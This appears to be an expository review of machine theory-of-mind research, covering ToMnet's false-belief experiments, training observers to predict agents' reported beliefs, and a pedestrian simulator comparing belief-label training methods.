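To test for false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues needed agents that could hold them. They used mazes of 11 by 11 squares with four coloured objects, a subgoal and up to six walls. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the subgoal and 1 for consuming its preferred object. Consuming any object ended the episode, so the agent did best to visit the subgoal first. When it stepped on the subgoal, the four objects had a 0.1 probability of instantly swapping places at random.

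The agents had memory but could see only a 5 by 5 window centred on themselves. Suppose an agent that likes blue passes the blue object on its way to the subgoal, and the objects then swap places while out of its sight. It will head back to where the blue object used to be, like Sally going to her basket.

The observer's input showed the whole maze, including the swaps, but not how far the agents could see. The observer was trained on 40 agents and tested on 40 others. Each set of 40 came from only 10 separately trained networks, each used four times with the colours relabelled so that it preferred a different object.

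ToMnet has no way to answer the question put to children in the Sally-Anne test. The researchers instead borrowed a method from work on infants and apes, where experimenters measure what a subject expects someone to do, for instance by tracking where it looks. They built scenarios in which an agent saw the blue object, moved right to the subgoal, and would then normally turn back left. By lengthening the path, they could put the blue object out of sight at the moment of the swap. They measured how far a swap reduced the probability of turning back:

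$$\Delta\pi_L = \frac{\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{no swap})-\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{swap})}{\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{no swap})}\times 100\%$$

The agents became much less likely to turn back when the swap was within two squares, but their behaviour did not change when it was farther away. ToMnet predicted the same pattern, including that agents that had not seen the swap would act on the old layout.

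The researchers then ran tests in ordinary mazes, using episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object before reaching the subgoal. They compared the agent's action probabilities with and without a swap, and did the same for ToMnet's predictions. Again, ToMnet predicted that nearby swaps would matter much more than distant ones. However, it also predicted that swaps outside the agent's field of view would have some effect on the next action, when they had none.

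The agents had learned in training that objects sometimes move, so an agent that found the blue object missing would change course. ToMnet's predictions of the agent's future positions also reflected this. In a version where the agents' windows ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, ToMnet had to infer from past episodes how far each agent could see. It correctly predicted that agents with small windows would miss swaps that agents with large windows would notice.

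Most surprisingly, an observer that had never seen a swap in training made qualitatively the same predictions in the ordinary mazes as one that had. It watched the same agents, which had been trained with swaps, but its own training included no examples of an agent being fooled by one.

### Did it learn about beliefs or about distance?

Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that "representational Theory of Mind can arise simply by observing competent agents acting in POMDPs". On their reading, ToMnet learned that agents act on their own lasting representations of the world, even when these are wrong. More simply, it may have learned that distant changes do not affect what an agent does next. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) include this test among those a network might pass by combining positions and distances, though they do not claim that ToMnet did so.

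The experiment cannot easily separate the two because an agent in these mazes sees only what is within its window, and walls apparently do not block its view. A swap that is out of sight is therefore always far away.

The soft boundary fits the simpler reading slightly better. An observer that had learned what the agents could see should predict a sharp cutoff at two squares, whereas one that had learned that objects influence agents less with distance should predict a gradual decline. But this is weak evidence, since a network that had learned what the agents could see might still predict the cutoff imprecisely.

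The observer that never saw a swap supports both sides. Its success rules out one deflationary explanation, which Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin put forward in a paper collected by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*. They rebuilt ToMnet and attributed its success mainly to pattern recognition, helped by training in which about 10% of the cases involved false beliefs. The original network did not need those cases. (They also left out the mental-state net and give no scores, so it is hard to compare their version with the original.)

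On the other hand, if objects never move in training, the old layout and the current one are always the same, so the observer can't learn from training that an agent follows the old layout when the two differ. It could still learn that agents usually ignore distant objects, because an agent that has not yet found the blue object behaves the same wherever that object is. This alone would make the observer's predictions insensitive to distant swaps.

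The measurements don't rule this out either. In the ordinary mazes, the researchers measured how much a swap changed the prediction, but not whether the prediction pointed toward the object's old location, so an observer that ignored distant objects would do well. In the hand-built scenarios, they did measure whether the agent turns back, but as a relative change, so an observer that gave turning back a probability of 0.3 with and without the swap would get the same score as one that gave it 0.9 both times.

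Still, the observer probably doesn't treat everything distant as irrelevant. These agents go back for objects they can no longer see, so such an observer would often mispredict them. The observer trained with swaps also had a reason to learn which layout an agent follows, since predicting from the current one would sometimes have led to errors. And no single distance explains the results for agents with different windows. More plausibly, the observer learned that an agent heads for the place where its preferred object was when it was last within the agent's range. This rule is close to attributing a belief, but it is uncertain whether the network would apply it to kinds of situation that it had not seen in training.

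### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The best test would use situations in which the two readings give different predictions. Suppose that walls block an agent's view, that it can see a long way down an open corridor, and that it has already seen the blue object:

| Situation | If only distance matters | If the agent's own representation matters |
|---|---|---|
| Objects swap nearby, behind a wall | The agent changes course | The agent heads for the old location |
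| Objects swap far away, in plain view | The agent heads for the old location | The agent changes course |
| Two agents stand in the same spot in identical mazes, but saw the blue object in different places | Both do the same | They head for different places |

Later tests use some of these devices. The stories in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) take place in three-room mazes and come in pairs, with the same character holding a true belief in one version and a false belief in the other. As *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) explains, a closed door stops the character from seeing what happens outside. In *ToM2Vec* (2026), a player in a simulated kitchen puts three ingredients in cupboards and leaves, and a second player moves them. The observer must then predict where the first player will look.

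Adding a wall or a door does not make the test convincing if the observer has trained on the same kind of case. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) trained a small network to compete for treats against a stronger opponent whose view was sometimes blocked by a wall. To choose well, the network had to account for what the opponent had seen. It had no component designed to represent beliefs, yet it scored at least 97% on the kinds of situation it had trained on. When trained on a narrower range, it did well on new kinds mainly where the right choice followed the pattern it had already learned, and poorly elsewhere. A convincing test of ToMnet would therefore exclude from training all cases of blocked vision involving swaps, while giving the observer some other way to learn that walls block sight.

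The same problem affects newer models. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* finds that shortcuts alone can give up to 99% accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks, and that questions about beliefs are especially prone to this because tracking states is often enough to answer them.

A study of apes used a stricter design. Apes had passed earlier false-belief tests, but they could have done so by following the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues gave some apes experience with an opaque barrier and others with a see-through one that looked the same from afar. The apes then watched a video in which a man hid behind such a barrier while someone moved an object and then took it away. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked significantly longer at the box where he had last seen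 the object. Both groups watched the same video, so the man's behaviour can't explain the difference. The evidence is modest, because the study tested only 30 apes and the two groups did not differ in where they looked first.

ToMnet could not take this test as it stands, because it sees the whole maze and has no viewpoint of its own. As a rough equivalent, researchers could let it learn from past episodes that a certain kind of tile blocks agents' view, without ever showing it an object being moved behind one. They could then move an object behind such a tile and see whether ToMnet predicts that the agent will go to the object's old location.

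Researchers could also look inside the observer. Aru and colleagues recommend training simple decoders on a network's internal states to find out what they represent, then removing parts of the network to see whether it still passes the test. In ToMnet, the natural place to look would be the mental-state net's grid. If a decoder found the blue object's old location there, researchers could edit that location and check whether the predicted path shifts to match. This second step is needed because the network might store the location without using it. If the network represents the agent's view of the maze, its predictions should also depend on the old locations of objects the agent has seen, but not on the old locations of objects it never came across.

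### What predicted actions leave out

Rabinowitz and colleagues make two criticisms of this kind of observer, the first being that it cannot state what an agent believes. If it predicts that the agent will turn left, a person can infer that the agent thinks the blue object is there. But that inference also depends on what the agent wants, and the agent might turn left simply to explore.

The other is that beliefs with no immediate effect on action are hard to extract. A swap moves all four objects, so an agent that likes blue may end up with false beliefs about the other three as well. Its belief about the pink object affects its path only if it thinks the object is in the way, since stepping on the object would end the episode. An observer trained only to predict actions therefore gains little accuracy from learning where the agent thinks the pink object is.

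## ToMnet trained to predict reported beliefs

To get around the limits of predicting only actions, Rabinowitz and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they trained ToMnet to also predict where each agent would say every object was. This training gives the pink object as much weight as the blue one, even if the agent only wants the blue one.

### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the agents learn to report their beliefs. Each agent is a network with a memory that carries information from one step to the next, and the layers that choose its actions read from this memory. The researchers attached a belief head to the same memory. At every step, it outputs a probability distribution for each of the four coloured objects and the subgoal. Each distribution covers the 121 squares of the maze and the possibility that the object is absent.

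Training compares this output with the true state of the maze. The loss for each object is $-\log$ of the probability that the head gave to the object's actual location. Because the head receives only the agent's past observations, it minimises its expected loss by reporting how probable each location is given those observations. Even this optimal report can be wrong when something changes out of the agent's sight.

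The rules of the maze determine what the best report is. Suppose an agent has seen all four coloured objects and steps on the subgoal when none of them is in view. The objects swap places with probability 0.1. If every rearrangement is equally likely, including the one that leaves everything in place, the blue object stays where it was in a quarter of the swaps. The agent should therefore give the blue object's old square a probability of

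$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.925,$$

and give 0.025 to each of the other three objects' squares. Its loss is about 0.08 if the blue object is still there and 3.69 if it has moved, which averages out to 0.35. If the agent reported 0.99 for the old square, the average would rise to 0.44, because the rare mistakes would cost more. So training on the truth produces agents that report false beliefs, ideally with the right degree of confidence.

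In the second stage, the observer gets a belief head with the same 122 options for each object. It sees the maze and the agent's movements, but not the agent's memory. The agent's reports serve only as belief labels. If $b_k(s)$ is the probability that the agent reported for object $k$ being at location $s$, and $\hat b_k(s)$ is the observer's prediction of that number, the loss is the cross-entropy

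$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{belief}} = -\sum_k \sum_s b_k(s)\,\log \hat b_k(s).$$

Suppose that a hidden swap has moved the blue object to the pink object's old square, and that the agent reports the probabilities calculated above. The table gives the blue object's share of the loss for three possible predictions:

| Observer's prediction | Old square | New square | Each of the other two | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
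| Matches the agent's report | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.35 |
| Hedges between the report and the truth | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Follows the true state of the maze | 0.025 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 3.60 |

The loss is lowest when the prediction matches the report, though it reaches zero only if the agent is certain. An observer that assumes the agent knows whatever the observer knows does very badly.

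### Predicting false reports

The researchers trained one observer on agents with a range of fields of view, from blind agents to ones with a 9 by 9 window. For each type of agent, they trained 33 networks and kept the 20 that earned the most reward, so the observer's data came only from fairly competent agents. They used half of those 20 to train the observer and half to test it.

In example mazes, the observer predicted that a swap within the agent's view would change the reported locations and that a hidden swap would not. The researchers then compared reports with and without a swap across many mazes. The observer correctly predicted that agents with small windows were more likely to report false beliefs. It also predicted that agents with 9 by 9 windows would update their reports after more distant swaps. However, as with actions, the observer predicted some change even after swaps that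 the agent could not have seen.

Some of this softness may be reasonable. If the observer cannot distinguish an agent with a 7 by 7 window from one with a 9 by 9 window, it also cannot determine whether the agent saw a swap four squares away. Its best prediction is then an average of the two possible reports. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the predicted actions also had a soft boundary when every agent had the same 5 by 5 window.

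The researchers compared the reports using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They chose it because a more common measure becomes unstable when one distribution gives almost no probability to an outcome, as belief reports often do. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much a prediction changed after a swap, not whether the predicted location was right. The researchers show some predicted locations in example mazes, but give no average accuracy for the belief predictions.

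Even so, these results help determine whether ToMnet learned about beliefs or only about distance. An observer that ignored distant objects could still predict many actions, but it would do badly at predicting reports, because that requires predicting where the agent thinks each object is. If the agent clearly remembers a distant blue object and the observer spreads its prediction evenly over 80 squares, the loss is about 4.4, compared with 0.35 for a matching prediction.

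The observer that never saw a swap in training is again the most informative case. An observer trained with swaps receives labels that include false beliefs, so it has seen examples of the right answer. Without swaps, any object the agent remembers is still where the agent last saw it, so the observer could have learned to copy the object's current location from the maze. It would then have predicted a changed belief after every hidden swap in the test. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that it did about as well as the observer trained with swaps, so it had probably learned to use where the object was when the agent could see it. This is better evidence for the richer reading than the action predictions are, although distance and visibility are still correlated in these mazes.

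### Inferring how far an agent can see

The researchers again limited how much information the character summary could hold, to find out what the observer had inferred about each agent's window from past episodes. Two of the numbers in the summary represented the agent's field of view, and three others represented its preferred object. Blind agents and agents with 3 by 3 windows were easy to tell apart, but agents with 7 by 7 and 9 by 9 windows were not.

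Blind agents are easy to recognise because they walk until they hit a wall and then turn. Agents with larger windows are hard to tell apart, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an agent is four squares from its preferred object, which it has not seen before. It steps toward the object with probability 0.9 if the object is visible to it, and with probability 0.3 if not.

A 9 by 9 window extends four squares in each direction, and a 7 by 7 window extends three. If the object is four squares away and the agent steps toward it, the odds that the agent has the larger window triple. Both kinds of agent can see the object from three squares away, so the remaining steps don't change the odds. An observer that started at even odds therefore gives the larger window a probability of 0.75. A 3 by 3 window extends only one square, so the same walk contains three steps that help distinguish it from a 9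 by 9 window, at distances of four, three and two. These steps raise the odds of the 9 by 9 window from even to 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96.

Agents with larger windows were also often slower to respond to a swap. In one example, the blue object appeared above an agent that wanted it, and the agent's next move hardly changed, though it usually went straight to the object after that. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that such an agent can afford to wait because the object will probably still be in view a step later. An agent with a 3 by 3 window might lose sight of the object after a single move, so it has more reason to react at once. This would make agents with the smallest windows easier to recognise, while a one-step delay could hide the difference between a 7 by 7 and a 9 by 9 window.

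Rabinowitz and colleagues also mention that telling the two larger windows apart may have little benefit. The training penalises the summary for the information it holds, so the observer may drop a distinction that hardly improves its predictions, even if the past episodes contain evidence for it. Researchers could check this by training a separate network to predict the window size directly from the past episodes. If it succeeded, the episodes did contain the evidence and the observer had discarded it.

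The observer also has to infer jointly what an agent can see and what it wants, because an agent that walks past the pink object may not have seen it or may not want it. A blind agent's behaviour cannot show a preference, so the observer uses what it would assume about any agent.

Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *In View or Out of View?*, study the same problem in robots that work with people. The robot assigns a probability to each possible viewing angle $\theta$ and updates it after every action $a_t$ that the person takes:

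$$b_t(\theta) \;\propto\; \hat\pi(a_t \mid h_t,\theta)\; b_{t-1}(\theta)$$

Here $h_t$ is what has happened so far, and $\hat\pi$ is a model of how someone with that viewing angle would act. They find that a robot that does not consider vision and task together may attribute an action to the wrong cause. For instance, a cook who ignores an onion may not have seen it, or may be looking for a plate. While the robot is unsure of the viewing angle, it acts as it otherwise would. In a study using a cooking game, 12 participants completed over three times as many subtasks when the robot used its estimate to help them from within their view.

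This method needs no belief labels, but it needs a model of how people act, which Fu and colleagues wrote by hand as a set of rules. If people do not follow these rules, the robot may misjudge what they can see. ToMnet instead learns the connection between sight and behaviour from examples, but it needs a great many.

### Reported beliefs and the beliefs that drive action

The target of the observer's belief loss is the output of the agent's belief head, although Rabinowitz and colleagues describe it as "the agent's true belief state". Removing the head from a trained agent would not change the paths it takes.

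The reported beliefs of the agent that was slow to go for the blue object had changed by the time of the swap, but its next move hardly changed. Perhaps the part of the network that chooses actions was not yet using information about the objects' locations that the belief head was already reporting. Or perhaps the agent was using the information, but had learned that there was no hurry. An observer that assumed rational planning might instead conclude that the agent had not noticed the object or did not much want it. We cannot tell from the report alone which explanation is right, because the report has no effect on the action.

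Learning to make reports may also have changed what the agents remember. The belief loss was part of their training, and the belief head shares its memory with the policy, so training favoured storing the locations of all five objects, including the three that the agent never seeks.

Networks can learn to hold information about beliefs without a belief head. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained networks with memory only to estimate how much reward each action would lead to. They worked out the correct belief state separately, exactly in small mazes and approximately in tasks with continuous movement. They then estimated how much knowing either the belief state or the network's memory reveals about the other (their mutual information). During training, the memory came to hold more information about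 the beliefs that mattered for the task and less about those that did not.

If the same is true of ToMnet's agents, an agent that wants the blue object would normally lose track of the pink one. Training it to report the pink object's location would then have partly created the belief that the observer learned to predict. The observer could be wrong to attribute such a belief to an agent without a belief head, even if it had predicted every report in training correctly.

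Another way to build an agent is to make its reports an input to its decisions. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, feed an agent's stated beliefs into the layers that choose its actions. Those layers also receive a "residual", a compressed summary of whatever else the agent has observed. If the residual contained the same information as the stated beliefs, the agent could ignore what it states, so training penalises any overlap between them. The part of the network that produces the beliefs learns only from the true state of the environment, not from rewards, which prevents the agent from learning to state false beliefs because they earn more reward.

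If such an agent states that a door is locked and the separation has worked, changing the statement to "unlocked" should change the agent's behaviour. An observer that learned to predict these statements would then be learning about beliefs that drive action. Oguntola and colleagues tested the design in a game where two agents try to keep an adversary from learning which of two landmarks is the target. When all the agents had stated beliefs, the average reward of the two hiding the target rose from 1.89 to 2.21, though their strategies looked much the same. These preliminary results from one simple game suggest that an agent can make its decisions through stated beliefs without doing worse.

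### How much of the belief comes from behaviour

ToMnet's input includes the whole maze and every step the agent takes. This information and the agent's window size are almost enough to work out what the agent should believe. A short program could place the window around each square on the agent's path and record where each object was when it was last inside the window. If an object had never been inside it, the program would spread the probability over the squares the agent had not yet seen. The window size is the only thing it would have to infer from past behaviour. The agent's preferences help predict where it will go next, but they are much less useful for working out what it has seen so far.

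The student looking for lunch presents a harder problem. He sets out with some idea of which truck is behind the building, and the observer can infer it only from his decision to go and look. ToMnet's agents have no such private expectations. They keep no memory between episodes, and they all learned in randomly generated mazes, so they should start each maze with much the same beliefs. The experiment therefore tests whether an observer can work out what an agent has had the chance to see. It gives little evidence about whether the observer could detect a belief that came from another source.

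Researchers could test this by modifying the experiment to give each agent a hint about the blue object's location at the start of an episode. They would make some hints false and hide all the hints from the observer. If an agent then walked confidently toward an empty corner, the observer would have to infer from the walk alone that the agent expected to find the object there.

Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not limit what the observer can see. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* uses three connected rooms and shows the observer only the room that the agent is in. In its false-belief test, the agent starts in a room with coloured keys, crosses a second room, and finds a box in the third whose colour shows which key it needs. It then goes back for the key, but the keys may have changed places. To predict where the agent will go, the observer has to remember both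 the colour of the box and where the keys were at the start. The memory-augmented network predicted the agent's future positions better than ToMnet did. But it has no belief head, so the test measures its understanding of false beliefs only through the behaviour it predicts.

### Whether belief training improves other predictions

Rabinowitz and colleagues do not compare observers trained with and without belief labels, so we can't tell from their results whether learning to predict reports makes an observer better at predicting actions. It might, because a label specifies where the agent thinks all five objects are at a given moment, whereas an action is one choice among five and may be consistent with many beliefs. Training on labels also encourages the observer to remember old locations, which it needs to do to predict the actions of an agent with a false belief.

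But belief training could take up capacity that the observer would otherwise use to predict actions. The training weights each kind of loss equally, but an observer that assigns equal probability to every option has a belief loss of $5\log 122 \approx 24$ and an action loss of only $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. Early in training, the belief reports could therefore influence what the network learns much more than the actions do.

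In a different task, *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) found that adding belief prediction improved intention prediction by at most 1.9 percentage points, from about 67.6% to 69.5%.

### Scarce labels and too many beliefs

Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that their method will scale in its current form, partly because it needs access to other agents' beliefs. Their observer trained on 32 million examples (2 million batches of 16), and a simulated agent can supply five complete probability distributions for each one. People state their beliefs much less often, and rarely as probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues leave open whether this sparser information would be enough.

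One remedy they suggest is for an observer to learn from its own mental states. The experiment with different fields of view shows a difficulty with this, because an observer that learns only from itself learns what an agent with its own field of view would believe. If it had a 9 by 9 window, it would overestimate how much an agent with a 3 by 3 window had seen. It would still have to infer the other agent's field of view and correct for the difference.

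Other researchers have tried training with less supervision. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets agents learn from each other's histories after the event, and *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) infers beliefs without any belief labels. But labels are also useful for testing. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that without them, researchers cannot tell whether a model has inferred a mental state or learned something that merely correlates with it.

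The second problem is that there are too many possible beliefs to predict them all. For five objects in a small maze, ToMnet's belief head outputs 610 numbers, which cover only the location of each object separately. A distribution over every combination of locations would need about 27 billion numbers, and would still leave out what the agent thinks about the walls or how likely the objects are to move. People get around this by working out what someone believes about a particular thing when they need to know it.

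Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest doing something similar by compressing an agent's beliefs into an embedding, a list of numbers that a network could then query. For example, the network might take the embedding and the question of whether the agent thinks the way to the blue object is clear, and return a probability. It would need to train on enough different questions to answer new ones correctly. This would reduce the number of outputs, but researchers would still need some way to check the answers.

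*ToM2Vec* tries something close to this in its simulated kitchen. It represents a player's mind as a few lists of numbers, and researchers can test how likely those lists make different written descriptions of the player's thoughts. As a player moves toward the dishes, descriptions about dishes should become more likely and those about onions less likely. The results suggest that training improves this updating. However, the descriptions concern the player's intentions, which its movements show more directly than they show its beliefs.

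Most of ToMnet's direct successors focus on behaviour. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes ToMnet+, which infers a social network from how agents interact with targets and predicts with over 80% accuracy where an agent wants to go. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts the design to teams, so one model can predict several types of teammate from the viewpoints of different observers. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin's reconstruction, in the collection edited by Alon and colleagues, predicts an agent's path one action at a time and includes no belief reports. The evidence that an observer like ToMnet can predict reported beliefs therefore still comes mainly from the original experiment.

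## A pedestrian simulator that measures what belief training adds

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* uses simulated pedestrians to compare observers trained with and without belief labels, a comparison the ToMnet experiments did not include.

An earlier study gave some reason to expect a benefit. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) used 75 recordings of people on a search-and-rescue mission in Minecraft. Hand-written rules tracked what each player had seen, and a network predicted which room or victim the player would go to next. Tying parts of the network to ten labelled concepts raised its accuracy from 73.0% to 84.0%. Three of the concepts recorded what the experimenters had told the player, such as whether the player knew that two beeps meant a critically injured victim was nearby. Without those three, accuracy was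 69.2%, or 77.9% if the network started from weights it had already learned. Labels for what people know therefore seemed to help, although the test set contained only about 15 recordings.

### The simulated pedestrians

The pedestrians choose among 24 destinations, four in each of six categories: classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home. All 24 are open, but an agent may wrongly believe that some are closed. The simulator simplifies an agent's belief state to 24 entries, each "open" or "closed".

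On each trip, the agent picks a category according to its preferences, then picks a place in that category that it thinks is open. If it thinks all four are closed, it picks a category again. Once it has picked a place, it walks there by a fairly short route. Its beliefs don't change along the way.

Suppose an agent goes out for food on 30% of its trips. It picks the canteen on half of those trips, the café on 30%, and each of two other places on 10%. If it comes to believe falsely that the canteen is closed, it will still go out for food on 30% of its trips, but it will go to the café on 60% of those and to each of the other two places on 20%.

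The training data consist of 2,040 trips by 15 agents. Each agent appears under eight belief patterns, always with the same preferences. In one pattern the agent has no false beliefs, and in each of the others it wrongly thinks three to five places are closed. The researchers kept two more patterns for testing, each with five such false beliefs. Eight of those ten beliefs also occur in training, so these patterns mostly test new combinations of familiar beliefs. Another 15 agents, with their own preferences, appear only in testing.

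### Three models with the same inputs

The researchers compared three models that predict where an agent is going. Each receives ten of the agent's past trips, chosen at random, along with five recent trips and some or all of the current path. The recent trips are included to reveal false beliefs. If an agent that usually eats at the canteen has lately been eating elsewhere, it may think the canteen is closed.

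The no-label model learns only from the agents' destinations. The auxiliary model also learns from the simulator's record of each agent's beliefs and preferences, using a belief head and a desire head. Its goal predictor can still use anything the network has extracted from the earlier trips. In the bottleneck model, the goal predictor receives only the 24 beliefs and 24 preferences inferred from the earlier trips, plus a summary of the current path. None of the models receives labels during testing.

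The auxiliary and bottleneck models minimise the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{goal}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{desire}} + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{belief}}$$

Within the belief loss, entries for places the agent thinks are closed count five times as much as the others, because they are rare.

The table shows how often each model's top choice was correct on the two new belief patterns. Random guessing would be correct 4.2% of the time.

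| Model | Known agents, half the path | Known agents, full path | New agents, half the path | New agents, full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 26.3% | 41.3% | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| Auxiliary training | 28.5% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 44.9% |
| Bottleneck | 34.4% | 51.9% | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Bayesian reference | 34.0% | 94.4% | 39.8% | 94.2% |

Auxiliary training helped only a little. With the full path, it raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for known agents and 3.3 for new ones. On the belief patterns from training, it lowered accuracy for new agents from 43.3% to 42.8%.

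The bottleneck added another 8.3 points for known agents and 11.0 for new ones, even though its goal predictor has less information to work with. Having less information may help when there are only 15 agents to learn from. The bottleneck reduces the earlier trips to 48 numbers, while the other two models use 128, so it has less room to memorise the habits of particular agents.

But the bottleneck's lead may not be reliable. The main comparison averaged three training runs of each model. In a separate check with five runs each, the auxiliary model was right 25.3% of the time on familiar patterns, compared with 19.6% for the bottleneck. When the researchers gave the agents many more false beliefs, the two models performed about equally well.

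The same comparison has had mixed results in other fields. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested models that had to predict through labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings. When identifying bird species, the best bottleneck model had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 16.2% for auxiliary training and 17.5% for a model without concept labels. When grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck model did about as well as auxiliary training.

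The Bayesian reference model uses inverse planning to infer the destination. It starts with how often the agent went to each place in the ten past trips and updates on every step of the current path. Like the food-truck model, it assumes a noisily rational walker, so a step is more probable the closer it brings the agent to its goal. The simulated agents move in close to the same way, so the researchers treat the model's accuracy as an approximate upper limit.

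With the full path, the reference model is almost always right because the path ends at the destination. The neural models do much worse because they average over all the steps and get no signal that the path has ended. Their accuracy on familiar patterns falls slightly when they are given the whole path instead of 90% of it. The half-path results are a better test of foresight, and the bottleneck roughly matches the reference model on them.

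### How well the bottleneck recovered beliefs

The bottleneck model got 76.1% of the belief entries right. But an agent thinks at most 5 of the 24 places are closed, so an observer that always answered "open" would score at least 79.2% on every trip. The eight training patterns have 3.25 closed places on average, so this observer would average 86.5% across them.

The model scores below this simple rule partly because its training loss penalises missing a closed place five times as heavily as a false alarm. A model that minimises this loss will call a place closed whenever the probability that the agent thinks so is above one in six. That lowers its overall accuracy but lets it find more of the false beliefs.

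A better measure is the F1 score for closed places, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of places the model labels closed that the agent thinks are closed. Recall is the share of the agent's false beliefs that the model finds.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An observer that always answers "open" finds no false beliefs, so its F1 is zero. The bottleneck model's F1 was 33.3%, which, together with its 76.1% accuracy, implies a recall of about 44% and a precision of about 27%. On an average trip, the model would find 1.4 of the agent's 3.25 false beliefs and wrongly attribute about four more to it.

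Zero is also an easy score to beat, since an observer that always answered "closed" would have perfect recall and 13.5% precision, for an F1 of 24%. The model scores higher than this, but not by much.

The researchers attribute the low score largely to the rarity of false beliefs. When they raised the share of closed entries to about 30%, F1 on test trips rose from 39% to 52%. But F1 tends to rise anyway when the target class becomes more common. Always answering "closed" would now score 46%, so the model's lead over that rule shrank from about 15 points to 6. The higher F1 is therefore weak evidence that the model got better at inferring beliefs.

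Part of the problem is that a few trips give little evidence of what an agent believes, so even an ideal observer would miss many of these false beliefs. If the agent that picks the canteen for half of its food trips thinks the canteen is closed, it goes to each of the other food places twice as often, so each trip to one of them doubles the odds that it holds this belief. Trips for any other purpose leave the odds unchanged. Starting from a probability of 13.5%, one trip to another food place raises it to 24%, two to 38%, and three to 56%. But on average, only 1.5 of the agent's five recent trips will be for food. If the agent would normally choose a place only a tenth of the time, each trip to an alternative raises the odds that it thinks the place is closed by just 11%.

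### Why good predictions are weak evidence of correct beliefs

To measure how much the inferred beliefs contributed, the researchers trained a version of the bottleneck without the belief head or the five recent trips. On familiar patterns, its accuracy in predicting goals was within one percentage point of the full model's. A version without inferred preferences did much worse. The full model's accuracy in predicting goals therefore provides almost no evidence about whether its inferred beliefs are right.

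A false belief about the canteen can affect only the 30% of trips that are for food. On those trips, the path soon shows the belief's effect. Once the agent has walked past the canteen toward the café, an observer can predict that it will go to the café without knowing why.

The Bayesian reference model is an even clearer example, because it has no variable for beliefs. It treats a place the agent thinks is closed like any other place the agent rarely visits. It still predicts the destination from half the path about as well as the bottleneck does.

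Training for better predictions can make the inferred beliefs worse. The bottleneck's F1 peaked at 40.4% early in training, then fell to 33.3% in the version the researchers selected for its goal accuracy. They think the training increasingly favoured goal prediction over finding false beliefs.

An earlier model by much the same team had no belief labels. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network with three layers of hidden variables, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. They tested it on 100 simulated pedestrians on a 3,185-point map of a real campus. They scored predictions with the Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. After a quarter of the path, the network scored 0.10 and ToMnet 0.86. The network also did better with all three layers than with one or two. But the pedestrians differed only in their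 preferences and always took the shortest path, so they had no false beliefs for the "belief" layer to represent. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that nothing tied the layers to actual mental states.

Conversely, a method can infer beliefs more accurately but predict behaviour less accurately. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* reports the two kinds of accuracy separately for methods that use language models to answer questions about short stories. On one set of stories, the AutoToM method got 97.9% of the beliefs and 84.7% of the actions right. The paper's own method, using the same language model, got 85.7% of the beliefs and 93.3% of the actions right.

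### Editing an inferred belief

With the bottleneck, researchers can change an inferred belief and see whether the predicted goal changes. This would not work on the auxiliary model, whose goal predictor does not use the belief head's output.

In the main test, the researchers gave the model half of a path, then edited the beliefs it inferred for the agent, marking the agent's actual goal as closed and the other three places in that category as open. They left the inferred preferences and the path unchanged. The test used trips to one of the agent's three favourite places.

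The edit lowered the predicted probability of the goal by only 0.015 for known agents and 0.024 for new ones. A simulated agent never goes to a place it thinks is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. The lost probability should have gone to the other places in the same category, since the agent picks the category first. Those places gained only about 0.006 in both groups, and the rest went to other categories.

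The result for known agents is also uncertain. The 206 trips came from only 15 agents, and trips by the same agent are not independent evidence. When the researchers first averaged the results for each agent, the fall in the goal's probability was borderline for known agents ($p = 0.052$) but still clear for new ones ($p = 0.0006$). The gain for the other places was no longer statistically significant in either group.

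Another check suggests that the goal predictor makes little use of which particular places an agent thinks are closed. The researchers shuffled the inferred beliefs and measured the change in predictions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average change was about 0.002, roughly the same as moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.53. Marking every place as open changed the predictions more, by about 0.024, which is like moving a probability from 0.5 to 0.61. The goal predictor may therefore depend more on the overall level of the belief entries than on the values for particular places.

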